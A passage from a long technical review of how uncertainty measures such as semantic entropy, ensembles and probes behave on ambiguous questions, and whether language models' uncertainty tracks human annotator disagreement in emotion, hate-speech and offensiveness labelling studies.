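If only one answer is right, H(p*) is zero and the error is −log of the probability the model gives to that answer. High entropy means that no answer, including the right one, has a probability close to 1, so the error can't be small. With two possible answers and the maximum entropy of 0.693, each answer has a probability of 0.5, and the error is 0.693 whichever is right. This guarantee weakens as the number of possible answers grows. With ten, a distribution with the same entropy can give one answer a probability of 0.865, so the error can be as low as 0.145.

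Low entropy does not guarantee a small error, because a model can be confident in a wrong answer, though a model with a low average loss can't be confidently wrong often. If the entropy is at most 0.325, the top answer has a probability of at least 0.9, so the error is at most 0.105 if that answer is right and at least 2.303 if it is wrong. If a model's average loss over all questions is 0.3 and 70% of its answers have entropy this low, confident mistakes can make up at most 13% of all questions (0.3 / 2.303), or 19% of the low-entropy ones, even if such mistakes caused all of the loss. At least 81% of the low-entropy answers must therefore have an error of at most 0.105.

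### Why it fails with several

Both arguments depend on there being one right answer. The table compares two models on a question with two possible answers, A and B.

| Model's probabilities for A and B | Entropy | Error if only A is right | Error if A and B are equally right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.99, 0.01 | 0.056 | 0.010 | 1.614 |

The model with lower entropy has the smaller error when only A is right, but the larger error when the truth is 50/50. If every question had two equally good answers, entropy would still be useful, but higher entropy would indicate a smaller error. As Tomov and colleagues point out, we don't know in advance how ambiguous a question is.

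No other calculation on the model's probabilities can solve this problem. Let p be any distribution the model might give over K answers. If the true distribution is also p, the error is zero. Now suppose the only right answer is j, the one with the lowest probability under p. The error is then −log pⱼ, which is at least log K because pⱼ is at most 1/K. Any score computed from p alone has the same value in both cases, so it can't distinguish a perfect model from a badly mistaken one.

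The same holds for votes: a probability of 0.6 for "sarcastic" could mean divided readers or a confused model.

However, this result only shows what could be true of a single question, not what is usually true. It compares the model's own distribution with a case in which the only right answer is the one to which the model assigns the lowest probability, which should be rare for a good model. Entropy could still track error over a whole data set, but this has to be tested. The proof also does not rule out methods that use more than p, such as the model's internal activations, its answers to related questions, or training on pairs of labels.

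Ensembles have a similar weakness. The usual measure of disagreement among models is the mutual information (MI), which is the entropy of their average distribution minus their average entropy. It is the epistemic part of Ahdritz and colleagues' decomposition. MI can't exceed the entropy of the average distribution, so when a question has one right answer, a high MI implies a high error for the average. But suppose three models are each certain of a different component of the fire triangle. MI is then log 3, or 1.10, the highest possible value for three answers. If the three answers are actually equally likely, the average matches the true distribution exactly and its error is zero. The true distribution could equal the average at any value of MI.

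High MI is still somewhat informative in this example because each model gets the distribution badly wrong, and it is misleading only about the average of their predictions. Low MI can also be misleading, because models that make the same mistake don't disagree.

### Answer distributions from Wikipedia

To test the measures, Tomov and colleagues needed questions with a known p*. They took questions that ask for a list of answers from MAQA and questions that often allow more than one reading from AmbigQA, and had GPT-4.1 mini reword each one to ask for a single answer. They then counted the passages in English Wikipedia that contain both a keyword from the question and one of the valid answers, and used another language model to check that each passage states the fact. For the fire triangle, the counts were 31 for heat, 32 for fuel and 25 for oxygen. For a princess in *Frozen*, they were 188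 for Elsa and 91 for Anna.

MAQA* had 468 questions and AmbigQA* had 2,553 after questions with a valid answer that never appeared were dropped. The average entropy of the answers was 1.11 in MAQA* and 0.64 in AmbigQA*.

The counts measure how often people write about a fact, not how many people voted for an answer. The argument for using them is that an ideal model with unlimited data would reproduce the frequencies in its training text, and Wikipedia stands in for that text. Two other text collections gave similar distributions, which shows that the counts are stable but not that they are the right target. Tomov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown that language models approach this distribution as data grow.

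The target is odd for a user who wants only one component of the fire triangle. A model that always answers "heat" is never wrong, but its error by this measure is 1.89 if we give the two missing answers a probability of 0.01 each, as Tomov and colleagues do for answers that never appear in their samples. That is as large as the error from giving the only right answer to a trivia question a probability of 0.15. Divergence suits votes better, because a model that always outputs "sarcastic" misses the disagreement when readers are divided.

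### Results by type of measure

Tomov and colleagues tested the base and instruction-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 14B, and used TriviaQA for questions with one answer. The results below give the probability that, of two questions, the one with the higher uncertainty score also has the larger error, so 0.5 is equivalent to random guessing. Each range covers either the six models or two ensembles of three models.

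| Measure | TriviaQA | MAQA* | AmbigQA* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Probability of the likeliest answer | 0.69–0.79 | 0.49–0.56 | 0.56–0.64 |
| SAR | 0.73–0.86 | 0.51–0.62 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Iterative prompting | 0.69–0.90 | 0.53–0.60 | 0.56–0.66 |
| Ensemble (MI) | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |
| Linear probe of internal states | 0.65–0.75 | 0.57–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |
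| Neural-network probe of internal states | 0.69–0.80 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.61–0.62 |

SAR gives more weight to the words and sampled answers that matter most to the meaning. Iterative prompting puts a possible answer into the question and measures how much the model's own answer changes. It was designed for ambiguous questions, but it does no better on them than semantic entropy. The ensembles were among the best methods on TriviaQA but did no better than chance on MAQA*.

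Scores on AmbigQA* are a little higher, largely because many of its questions have one answer that dominates the counts. The measures perform worse on questions whose true distribution has higher entropy. On the most ambiguous questions, several measures rank the errors in reverse order, as in the two-model example.

As models get larger, entropy becomes a better measure on TriviaQA but a worse one on MAQA*. Between the 1-billion-parameter and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3, semantic entropy's score rises from 0.78 to 0.93 on TriviaQA but falls from 0.69 to 0.52 on MAQA*. A small model has often learned none of the valid answers, so its samples are both varied and wrong, and high entropy coincides with high error. A large model has usually learned some of them, so variation in its samples is a less reliable sign that it lacks the answers. Instruction training causes a different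 problem by making models give the same answer in every sample most of the time, even when several answers are valid.

The probes predict the error from a language model's activations just before it answers. On MAQA*, the linear probe beats semantic entropy for all six models, by 0.04 to 0.07. This doesn't quite support Tomov and colleagues' conclusion that these activations, too, hold no information beyond the answer distribution. Each probe also learned from only about 312 of the 468 MAQA* questions, because the rest were held back for testing. A larger data set might reveal a stronger signal.

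Part of the drop in scores from TriviaQA to MAQA* and AmbigQA* may come from noise in the target, because the answer distributions in those two datasets are estimates, while the right answer to a trivia question is known. When Tomov and colleagues allowed for uncertainty in the counts, scores fell further. At the most cautious setting, the score for semantic entropy on MAQA* fell from 0.55 to 0.50 for Gemma 3 12B. They treat this as support for their conclusion, but a noisier target would lower the score of a good measure too.

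### When any valid answer counts as correct

Yang, Yoo and Lee (2025), who created the original collection, *MAQA*, had found a much milder effect. MAQA has 2,042 questions about world knowledge, mathematics and common sense, and the model has to list every answer. Yang and colleagues tested whether the entropy of the first token of each listed answer predicted that the answer was correct. They compared the results with those for single-answer questions on similar subjects.

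On world knowledge, entropy predicted correctness with an AUROC between 0.69 and 0.81 across six models when questions had one right answer, and between 0.64 and 0.70 when they had several. The AUROC was lower on the list questions in mathematics (0.55 to 0.67) and close to chance in common sense (0.49 to 0.56). Yang and colleagues attribute these lower scores to models becoming overconfident in the other answers after reasoning their way to a first one. Agreement between five repeated responses predicted correctness in all three subjects. Yang and colleagues conclude that both measures remain useful when a question has several answers.

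Their study differs from Tomov and colleagues' in two main ways. They have models list all the answers instead of naming one, and they ask whether an answer is correct instead of how far the model's probabilities are from a target distribution.

*Why Don't You Know?* by Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) helps separate these two differences. They rewrote MAQA questions in three versions: one with a single right answer, one for which any of several answers is right, and one that lacks information needed to answer it. After people checked the rewrites, 539 sets of three remained. As in Tomov and colleagues' study, the model gives one answer, but any valid answer counts as correct. The three instruction-trained models are also the same.

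Goloburda and colleagues use the prediction rejection ratio (PRR), which measures how quickly accuracy improves as one discards the most uncertain answers. A score of 0 means the improvement is no better than from discarding answers at random, and 1 means the answers are discarded in a perfect order.

| PRR | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, one right answer | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
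| Semantic entropy, several | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| Semantic density, one right answer | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Semantic density, several | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| Stated confidence, one right answer | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| Stated confidence, several | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.40 |

Semantic entropy does as well with several answers as with one for two of the three models. On MAQA*, it scored only 0.53 to 0.55 with the same models, barely above chance. The sizes of the drops can't be compared because PRR and the earlier score are on different scales. But the models name a single answer in both studies, so most of the disagreement with Yang and colleagues probably comes from the target, since repeating one valid answer counts as an error when the target is divergence and as a success when it is correctness.

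The other rows show that scoring by correctness doesn't help every measure. Semantic density, the share of probability on answers close in meaning to the one given, drops sharply for Llama and Gemma, perhaps because both valid alternatives and wrong answers lower it. Stated confidence becomes less informative for all three models.

Entropy can also be a misleading guide to correctness. A model that is asked to name something a fire needs, and splits its answers evenly between heat, fuel and oxygen, has an entropy of 1.10 nats and is always right. If it is asked which country has the longest coastline and splits its answers evenly between Canada, Russia and the United States, its entropy is the same, but it is right only a third of the time. Entropy is still useful if a model that doesn't know the answer usually spreads its guesses more widely than an even three-way split.

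### Predicting errors with an ambiguity score

If entropy means different things on clear and ambiguous questions, estimating how ambiguous a question is should help to interpret the entropy. Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026) test this in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*. They use six measures, including semantic entropy, SAR and iterative prompting, to predict whether a model's answer will match any of the valid ones. The data sets are AmbigQA, TriviaQA and a small set of yes-or-no questions with conflicting evidence.

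A small network first estimates the probability â that a question is ambiguous. In the "gated" version, two further networks predict error from the uncertainty measures, one for clear questions (Eᵤ) and one for ambiguous questions (Eₐ), and â sets the weights:

error score = (1 − â) × Eᵤ + â × Eₐ

A second version keeps a single error predictor and adds a multiple of â to the score used to decide which answers to reject. For comparison, Staliūnaitė and colleagues also replaced â with the data set's own ambiguity label. The table shows PRR for Qwen3-14B with the gated version.

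| Data set and measure | No ambiguity information | Predicted ambiguity | Ambiguity labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA, semantic entropy | 0.421 | 0.513 | 0.471 |
| AmbigQA, all six measures | 0.555 | 0.571 | 0.575 |
| TriviaQA, semantic entropy | 0.641 | 0.759 | 0.673 |
| TriviaQA, iterative prompting | 0.204 | 0.568 | 0.196 |
| TriviaQA, all six measures | 0.787 | 0.795 | 0.788 |

Predicted ambiguity improves the results in every row, often by more than the labels used to train the predictor. Staliūnaitė and colleagues suggest that a graded probability holds more information than a yes-or-no label. That may be part of the reason, but there is probably another cause. With iterative prompting, the labels bring no gain, while the predictions raise PRR from 0.204 to 0.568, so most of that gain can't come from knowing which questions are ambiguous.

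More likely, â carries other information about the model's answers. On AmbigQA, single uncertainty measures identify ambiguous questions with an AUROC of at most 0.55 for Llama 3.1 8B, while internal representations reach 0.71 to 0.73 and the ambiguity network reaches 0.72. An error predictor that uses only one weak measure would improve with that extra information, whatever it was about.

The column with labels therefore better shows what ambiguity itself adds. The gain is 0.03 to 0.05 for semantic entropy, and 0.02 or less when all six measures are used. The labels are imperfect, since a language model produced those for TriviaQA. Staliūnaitė and colleagues also chose their settings on the same AmbigQA and TriviaQA questions they report results on, which tends to inflate the scores.

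On the yes-or-no questions, the labels raise PRR for semantic entropy from 0.086 to 0.968, almost entirely because of the scoring. Both "yes" and "no" count as correct when a question is ambiguous, so every model got all of the ambiguous questions right, and the label alone is enough to predict that an answer to one of them will be scored as correct.

### Going beyond the answer distribution

*What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026), a later paper that shares some authors with *The Illusion of Certainty*, tries a method that uses more than the model's answers to the original question. It gives the example "Who voiced the snake in The Jungle Book?". The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. A model that has information about only one of the films will answer consistently, with low entropy, so its consistency isn't evidence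 that the question is clear.

Their method, CircleClar, prompts the model several times for all plausible answers. For each answer, the model writes a clearer question that only that answer should fit, such as one that names the 1967 film. The model then answers the clearer question several times, and CircleClar keeps the original answer if the model reliably gives it again. The kept answers are an estimate of which valid answers the model has learned. The non-identifiability proof doesn't rule this out, because the answers to the clearer questions are new evidence.

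Tang and colleagues score the estimated sets by F1, which penalises both missing and false answers. On 100 carefully checked questions, CircleClar scored 0.74 with GPT-5.4-mini, and the best alternative scored 0.64. With the stronger GPT-5.5, an older method that also generates clarifications scored 0.78, compared with 0.69 for CircleClar. A model that consistently repeats a factual mistake will also pass the check.

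CircleClar scored only 0.49 with GPT-5.5 on ordinary AmbigQA questions, and Tang and colleagues attribute much of the difference to errors and gaps in the annotations. AmbigQA* uses answers from the same source, and if a valid answer is missing from the list, a model that gives it will appear wrong. This is another reason to suspect that noise lowered the scores on AmbigQA*.

One can also ask the model why it is uncertain. In *Beyond "I Don't Know"*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models more than 3,500 questions. For each question, the model could answer, say that the question was ambiguous or incomplete, or say that it was beyond the model's abilities. Ren and colleagues judged the last option by whether the model chose it on answerable questions that it failed to answer correctly.

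Models were mostly better at identifying faulty questions than at recognising their own limits. On questions that require knowledge, Gemini 3 Flash had an F1 of 0.72 for faulty questions and 0.29 for its own limits. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 0.70 and 0.04. Claude Sonnet 4, however, scored above 0.8 on both for mathematical questions. Switching the largest Qwen3 model to its reasoning version raised its accuracy on mathematics from 79% to 80% but lowered its F1 for recognising its own limits from 0.85 to zero. Ren and colleagues suspect that training on hard problems teaches models to expect a solution, so that they classify a question as faulty when they fail to find one. The benchmark has no category for questions with several valid answers, so a good score doesn't show that a model can recognise them.

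All these tests rely on answer lists or counts that may be wrong. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by simulating the process that produces the answers. In one of its three simulations, hidden factors determine whether a journal accepts a paper, and the model reads a memo that reveals only some of them. Because the researchers wrote the rules, they can calculate the exact chance of acceptance given the memo, which is 0.860 in one example. They can therefore measure the divergence term directly for every case.

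Dai and colleagues tested 16 models, each of which saw 25 memos with known outcomes before making a prediction. GPT-5.6 Terra had the lowest divergence on peer review, and Sonnet 5.5 had the lowest on the other two simulations (loan defaults and covert messages between AI systems). The study compares the probabilities that models report, not measures such as semantic entropy. Running those measures on the same memos would show how much of the drop on MAQA* and AmbigQA* remains when the true distribution is known exactly.

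## Do language models become uncertain where people disagree?

In tests on emotions, hate speech, offensive language and preferences between chatbot answers, language models usually become more uncertain as people disagree more, but only a little. An average rise can help sort a large collection into clear and contested texts. But no calculation on a model's probabilities can prove that a particular text divides people, because a confused model can produce the same probabilities.

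### Emotions in Reddit comments

*LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used GoEmotions, a collection of about 58,000 Reddit comments. Three to five people labelled each comment with any of 27 emotions or "neutral". The study sampled 2,000 comments: 500 on which all annotators chose the same emotion, 500 on which no two annotators shared a label, and 1,000 on which they partly agreed.

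The researchers gave four language models the list of labels, without examples or extra training, and asked which emotions each comment expressed. Each model answered ten times at each of four temperatures (0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1). Temperature works as it does in temperature scaling, but is applied while the model generates its answer. At 0 the model always picks the most probable token, and higher temperatures make it more likely to pick others. The researchers pooled the 40 answers and treated them as the model's distribution. Including a second data set of the same size, they collected 640,000 answers. For comparison, they also used a RoBERTa model trained on GoEmotions.

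They measured the gap between model and people by Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the square of Jensen–Shannon distance and also runs from 0 to 1. If three annotators each choose a different emotion and a model always gives the same one of those three, the divergence is 0.46.

| Model | Divergence from people | Correlation between model and human entropy | Extra emotions per comment |
|---|---|---|---|
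| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.558 | 0.228 | 0.57 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.587 | 0.204 | 0.76 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.584 | 0.219 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.453 | 0.235 | 0.12 |
| RoBERTa, trained on GoEmotions | 0.299 | 0.471 | not reported |

The correlations measure how similarly the two entropies rank the comments. If both entropies followed bell curves, a correlation of 0.22 would mean that, in a pair of comments, the one people disagree about more also has the higher model entropy about 57% of the time. RoBERTa's correlation of 0.47 would raise that to about 66%, while chance would give 50%. The sample also makes the task easier than usual, because half of it comes from the two extremes of agreement, which make up only a fifth of the whole collection.

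RoBERTa's lead may be inflated too. Inoshita and colleagues say they drew the 2,000 comments from the whole collection, so RoBERTa was probably trained on many of them.

For all five models the divergence grew as people agreed less. But the language models did badly even on the unanimous comments, with divergences between 0.31 and 0.56, compared with 0.10 for RoBERTa. Part of the reason is probably the length of their lists. The prompt told the models to select every emotion that applies, and the last column of the table adds up the reported differences between how often the model and people named each label. Three of the models named between half an emotion and a whole emotion too many per comment. If everyone chooses "annoyance" and a model always answers "annoyance" and "disapproval", the divergence is 0.31, though the model never wavered. Qwen3-8B, which came closest to people, also came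 closest to the right number of labels. (Inoshita and colleagues put its lead down to caution, since it leans towards "neutral" and so avoids large errors.)

Listing more than one emotion per answer also raises the entropy. A model that gives the same two emotions in all 40 answers has an entropy of 1 bit. GPT-5.4-mini's entropy had a correlation of 0.216 with human entropy at temperature 0, where its answers should hardly vary, and 0.209 at temperature 1. Any information its answers carry about disagreement seems to come from how many emotions it lists, and asking again seems to add none. Some randomness did help Qwen3-8B, whose correlation rose from 0.114 at temperature 0 to 0.209 at 0.3 and then stayed there.

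Models matched people best on emotions that have their own vocabulary. The correlation between how often a model chose "gratitude" for a comment and how often people did was 0.63 to 0.76, compared with 0.10 to 0.15 for "approval" and 0.06 to 0.18 for "realization". Inoshita and colleagues scored each emotion by how closely its name resembles the comments that carry it and how often those comments contain a word from an emotion dictionary. This score correlated at 0.51 with how well models matched people. They conclude that models rely on words such as "thank" and miss what a reader has to infer. That may be so, but people probably also disagree more about which comments express realization, and a model can't correlate well with unstable labels.

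Correcting the distributions afterwards helped a little. The best method was isotonic regression, which fits a never-decreasing curve for each emotion to convert the model's rate into the human rate. Fitted on four fifths of the comments and tested on the rest, it cut the divergence by 12% to 14% for three models and raised it slightly for Qwen3-8B. Temperature scaling cut it by 1% to 4%. An isotonic curve can remove surplus "disapproval", but it gives comments with the same original rate the same corrected rate, so it can't be used to tell which of them divide people.

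In the second data set, EmoBank, people rated sentences from 1 to 5 on how pleasant, how excited and how much in control they make the reader feel. Qwen3-8B again had the smallest average error, 0.41 points, but its ratings followed people's less closely than GPT-5.4-mini's did, with a correlation of 0.49 against 0.67 for pleasantness. Qwen3-8B mostly gave ratings near the middle of the scale, which keeps errors small even when the ratings reflect little about the sentence.

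### Forty answers from one model

Forty people who read a comment each bring their own history to it, whereas forty answers from one model are all draws from a single distribution. Drawing more answers only estimates that distribution more precisely. This is closer to asking one forgetful person the same question forty times, which measures how torn that person is but can't reveal that someone else would firmly disagree. Inoshita and colleagues say they don't take temperature sampling to simulate human disagreement.

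The spread of the answers also depends on the temperature, which the experimenter chooses. Suppose 70% of people call a reply sarcastic, and a model gives "sarcastic" a probability of 0.7 at temperature 1. At temperatures of 0.7, 0.3 and 0, that probability rises to 0.77, 0.94 and 1. If the experimenter pools equal numbers of answers from all four temperatures, 85% of them would be "sarcastic", and the model would look overconfident even though it matches people at temperature 1.

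*Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) tried to simulate a crowd by telling a model to play different individual experts. The experts' profiles included their writing and dissertations, but the predictions hardly varied. Predictions varied much more between models from different companies.

### Asking the model for the vote share

Instead of sampling answers, one can ask the model what share of people would choose a label, which gives a verbalised distribution. Ni and colleagues compared the two methods in their study of annotator disagreement. They tested 60 settings, combining five model sizes from 8 to 671 billion parameters, three kinds of reasoning, prompts with and without examples, and the two methods.

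They ran these on five yes-or-no data sets. One is about whether a post from the social network Gab is hate speech, and another is about which of two chatbot answers is more helpful. The other three are about whether a GoEmotions comment expresses a positive, negative or ambiguous emotion, with one data set for each. They took 1,000 random items from each data set, plus 200 high-disagreement items on which the minority had between a third and half of the votes.

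Ni and colleagues score the predictions in two ways. If p is the share of people who say yes, the variance of their votes is p(1 − p), which is largest at an even split. Variance correlation measures whether predicted variance is high on the items where human variance is high. Distributional alignment is the average absolute gap between predicted and actual shares, so a lower score is better.

If 30%, 40% and 50% of people call three posts hateful, a model that predicts 70%, 60% and 50% has a perfect variance correlation, because the variance, p(1 − p), is the same for 30% and 70% and for 40% and 60%. But its predictions are off by 20 points on average. A model that predicts 50%, 40% and 30% is off by only 13 points on average, but its variance correlation is −0.85 because it ranks the posts in reverse order. The first model would be better at picking posts for human review, and the second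 at estimating how many people call a post hateful.

The table gives the share of matched comparisons that the option named first won. The 64% is a count from the full results.

| Comparison | Variance correlation, random items | Alignment, random items | Majority label, random items | Alignment, high-disagreement items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalised against sampled | 95% | 92.5% | 28% | 98% |
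| Trained on checkable answers against trained conventionally | 40% | 62% | 36% | 18% |
| Conventional model with written reasoning against without | 64% | 72% | 66% | 70% |

Verbalised distributions beat sampled ones in almost every comparison except predicting the majority label, but the comparison was not quite fair to sampling. Ni and colleagues asked the model ten times which label annotators would most likely give. A model that knew the vote was 60/40 should give the same answer every time, so its sampled distribution would be off by 40 points. Like the exact predictor under ECE, it fails because the question is about the majority. Asking the model for its own judgement would have been a fairer test of sampling, which might then have lost by less.

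Even the better method identifies contested items only moderately well. The highest variance correlation for any language model was 0.46 on hate speech, 0.44 on negative emotions, 0.27 on positive emotions, 0.23 on chatbot preferences and 0.18 on ambiguous emotions. A model can achieve part of the hate-speech correlation simply by recognising posts that nobody would object to. A small DeBERTa model trained on the vote shares of at most 2,000 items did better on every data set except chatbot preferences, where its correlation was 0.02.

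Showing the language models five example posts with their vote shares improved alignment on random items in 80% of the hate speech comparisons, but in none of the preference comparisons. Larger models tended to do better, but size helped more with the majority label than with the division of votes.

### Training on questions with checkable answers

The second row of the table concerns reasoning models. Developers train these partly by reinforcement learning on math and programming problems, where a program can check the model's answers and reward correct ones. Ni and colleagues paired the DeepSeek-R1 family with conventional models built on the same base models and trained on human ratings of their answers. On high-disagreement items, the reasoning models won only 18% of comparisons.

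A poor score on these items doesn't necessarily mean that this training makes models blind to disagreement. Every high-disagreement item has a vote share between one third and two thirds, so a model that answered "50%" without reading the text would never be off by more than 0.17. Nearly all of the language models' average errors were larger than that. The lowest error on the contested preferences, 0.094, came from a small ModernBERT model trained on vote shares, whose variance correlation on random preferences was 0.003. It had learned nothing about which pairs divide people and presumably kept its predictions near 50%.

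Lee and colleagues observed the same effect in 2023. On the 100 most contested ChaosNLI items, Stable Vicuna came closest to the human votes because it spread its probability widely, even though it was the least accurate model on most of the full data sets. They dismissed the result as a coincidence.

So the 18% may mostly reflect reasoning models giving more extreme shares. The results on random items fit this reading. Most of those items are not very divisive, so extreme answers are often right, and the reasoning models won 62% of comparisons on alignment. Ni and colleagues write that reasoning models have no significant advantage on random items, although their own table marks the 62% as significant at the 5% level. Variance correlation is the most direct measure of whether a model can find contested items. The reasoning models won 40% of those comparisons, which was not a significant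 difference.

Conventional models improved when the prompt asked them to write out their reasoning, so writing out reasoning is not itself the problem. Forcing the reasoning models to continue after they had finished rarely changed much. Chen and colleagues' results on ChaosNLI are consistent with these findings, but they compared each model with itself, so their results don't show the effect of the training.

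Ni and colleagues suggest that training on problems with one answer teaches models to apply the annotation guideline as if everyone would read it the same way, while conventional models consider how people with different backgrounds might react. They read the responses of DeepSeek-R1 and its conventional counterpart V3 to 40 hate-speech posts and saw this contrast in 85% of cases. For posts attacking "the left", for example, R1 reasoned that the left is not a protected group, whereas V3 considered that people on the left might take offence.

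This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The 40 posts were those on which the two models' predictions differed most, so they can't show how common the pattern is. What a model writes before answering also may not determine its answer. And four of the five reasoning models were smaller ones that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1's responses, without reinforcement learning of their own. An easy test would be to remove the guideline from the prompt, which should shrink the gap between the two kinds of model if the explanation is right.

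In 87.5% of the cases that Ni and colleagues read, V3's prediction was closer to an even split than R1's. They use this difference in hedging to explain why conventional models do better on divisive items and reasoning models do better on random ones.

### Offensive tweets

Lu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Is LLM an Overconfident Judge?*, tested 12 models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o and o1, on the full collection of 10,753 tweets from which Sandri and colleagues drew their disputed ones. They asked the models whether each tweet was offensive, yes or no, at five temperatures from 0 to 1, and took the share of yes answers as the model's confidence that it was. They then compared that share with the share of annotators who called the tweet offensive. They scored o1 only on accuracy because it doesn't allow a choice of temperature.

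The table shows results for GPT-4o, which had the lowest error. For comparison, the last two columns give the calculated error of a model with GPT-4o's accuracy that never changed its answer, and of a model whose answers always split evenly.

| Human vote | Accuracy | Squared error | Error if always certain | Error if always 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 94.0% | 0.051 | 0.060 | 0.25 |
| 4 to 1 | 80.7% | 0.127 | 0.156 | 0.09 |
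| 3 to 2 | 59.9% | 0.193 | 0.240 | 0.01 |

The fall in accuracy is less serious than it looks, because a randomly chosen annotator agrees with a three-to-two majority only 60% of the time, and GPT-4o did as well on these tweets. The squared error is better evidence of whether the models became uncertain. On a three-to-two tweet, any hedging brings a model closer to the vote, yet GPT-4o's error was only a fifth lower than that of a model that never hedges. Gemini 1.5's error was 0.250, almost exactly what it would have been with complete certainty.

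Lu, Ma and colleagues also report that the correlation between GPT-4o's confidence and the votes falls from 0.81 on unanimous tweets to 0.23 on three-to-two tweets. They interpret this as a failure to recognise uncertainty, but the correlation on three-to-two tweets can't show whether the model was uncertain. The share of people who found such a tweet offensive is always either 0.4 or 0.6, so the correlation can only show whether the model leans to the same side as the majority.

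The best evidence for overconfidence is that the models rarely changed their answers. Agreement between a model's own answers at different temperatures, measured by Cohen's kappa, stayed above 0.75 even on tweets that split annotators three to two. Low temperatures raise kappa, as in the pooling example, but not that far. If a model gave its preferred label a probability of 0.7 on every such tweet, and preferred each label half the time, its kappa would be about 0.49, so the models were surer than that about tweets on which people split 60/40.

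They also leaned toward calling tweets offensive. When three of five annotators thought a tweet harmless, the models on average called it offensive more than half the time. As with emotions, vocabulary mattered. Four models that Lu, Ma and colleagues examined more closely averaged an F1 of 84% on disputed tweets with swear words and 55% on sarcastic ones.

*Bridging the Gap* (2025) asked models to predict individual votes or vote shares on the same collection and found that they predict the majority label well but represent the disagreement poorly. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026), also on content moderation, reports that larger models are more confident than smaller ones and further from human labels. Uncertainty still increased with annotator disagreement in all of its models.

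### Reading the probabilities directly

Researchers can measure a model's uncertainty without sampling its answers if they have its token probabilities. Moore, Roberts and Watson (2025), in *Human-Alignment and Calibration of Inference-Time Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, used the token probabilities of ten small models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on 2,998 multiple-choice questions from opinion surveys. They compared the entropy of each model's probabilities over the answer letters with the entropy of the survey responses. The correlation was at least 0.5 for every model, more than twice what Inoshita and colleagues found for emotions.

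The models' preferences had little in common with people's. Their top choice matched the public's between 27% and 43% of the time, compared with about 26.5% for guessing, and they ranked the options no better than chance. Moore and colleagues conclude that a model's uncertainty can resemble people's even when its preferences don't.

Some of the 0.5 may simply reflect the number of options, which varied between questions and averaged 3.8. More options allow more entropy. An even split has an entropy of 1 bit with two options and 2 bits with four. A model that spread its probability evenly over whatever options it saw would therefore have higher entropy on questions with more options, where people's answers also tend to be more scattered. Moore and colleagues don't describe correcting for this, either by dividing by the maximum possible entropy or by comparing only questions with the same number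 of options.

### When models disagree with each other

Different models disagree with each other on contested texts far more than one model disagrees with itself. On tweets that split annotators three to two, Lu, Ma and colleagues found a kappa below 0.4 between many pairs of models, and only 0.28 between GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5. On tweets where annotators were unanimous, kappa was generally above 0.6.

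In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) tested this with newer models. They took yes-or-no labelling tasks from 14 political science studies, such as whether a text contains negative campaigning, and drew 100 texts from each. All three labelled every text separately, without discussing hard cases, and 13 models labelled the texts using the same written instructions. The newest model was GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, and OpenAI has since released stronger ones.

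Disagreement among the models here means the chance that two models drawn at random, with repeats allowed, give different labels. In the seven studies where the human coders agreed more, this chance was 7.5% on texts with a unanimous human label and 25% on texts that split the coders. In the other seven studies, it was 8.5% and 23.9%. Some of the increase may come from the weaker models, which include Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, mislabeling harder texts.

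Most individual models were also more sensitive to small changes in the prompt when the coders disagreed about a text. Running one model repeatedly could reveal ambiguity too, with varying success.

Disagreement among the thirteen models is better for choosing texts for people to look at than for estimating how many people would say yes, because the models are not a sample of the public. Their developers train them on overlapping text, so they can all miss the same reading. Three out of four random pairs of models agreed even on the texts the coders disagreed on.

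Reading those texts can also show that the disagreement was avoidable. For one study of whether officials were discussing an adversary's domestic politics, Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the instructions with clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases. Agreement among the three coders rose from 0.27 to 0.64, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and most of the recent models also agreed more closely with the coders. A model that accurately predicted the first set of votes would largely have been predicting the effect of vague instructions.

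## How few votes distort the target and the score

Most of the vote shares that researchers compare models with come from three to six annotators, which is a small sample even when the instructions are clear. A model's prediction can differ from a vote share because the model predicts people's answers badly or because those few annotators happened to lean one way. Averaging over many items doesn't remove this sampling error, which under some measures favours models that understate disagreement.

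### The LeWiDi-2025 competition

*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* describes the third edition of Learning with Disagreements (LeWiDi), which had four data sets and two tasks and received predictions from fifteen teams. In one task, a system predicts the distribution of labels on each item. In the other, it predicts the label a particular annotator gave.

The organisers scored distributions over unordered labels by Manhattan distance, the sum of the absolute differences between predicted and observed shares. This is twice the total variation distance. For ratings on a scale they used Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the predicted votes must move along the scale to match the observed ones. Predicting a 5 where people said 6 therefore gives a smaller distance than predicting a 1.

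| Data set | Annotators per item | Labels | Distance | Baseline | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irony | 2 to 21, average 5 | yes or no | Manhattan | 0.518 | 0.422 |
| Sarcasm | 4 to 6 | 1 to 6 | Wasserstein | 1.170 | 0.746 |
| Paraphrases | 4 | −5 to 5 | Wasserstein | 3.231 | 0.983 |
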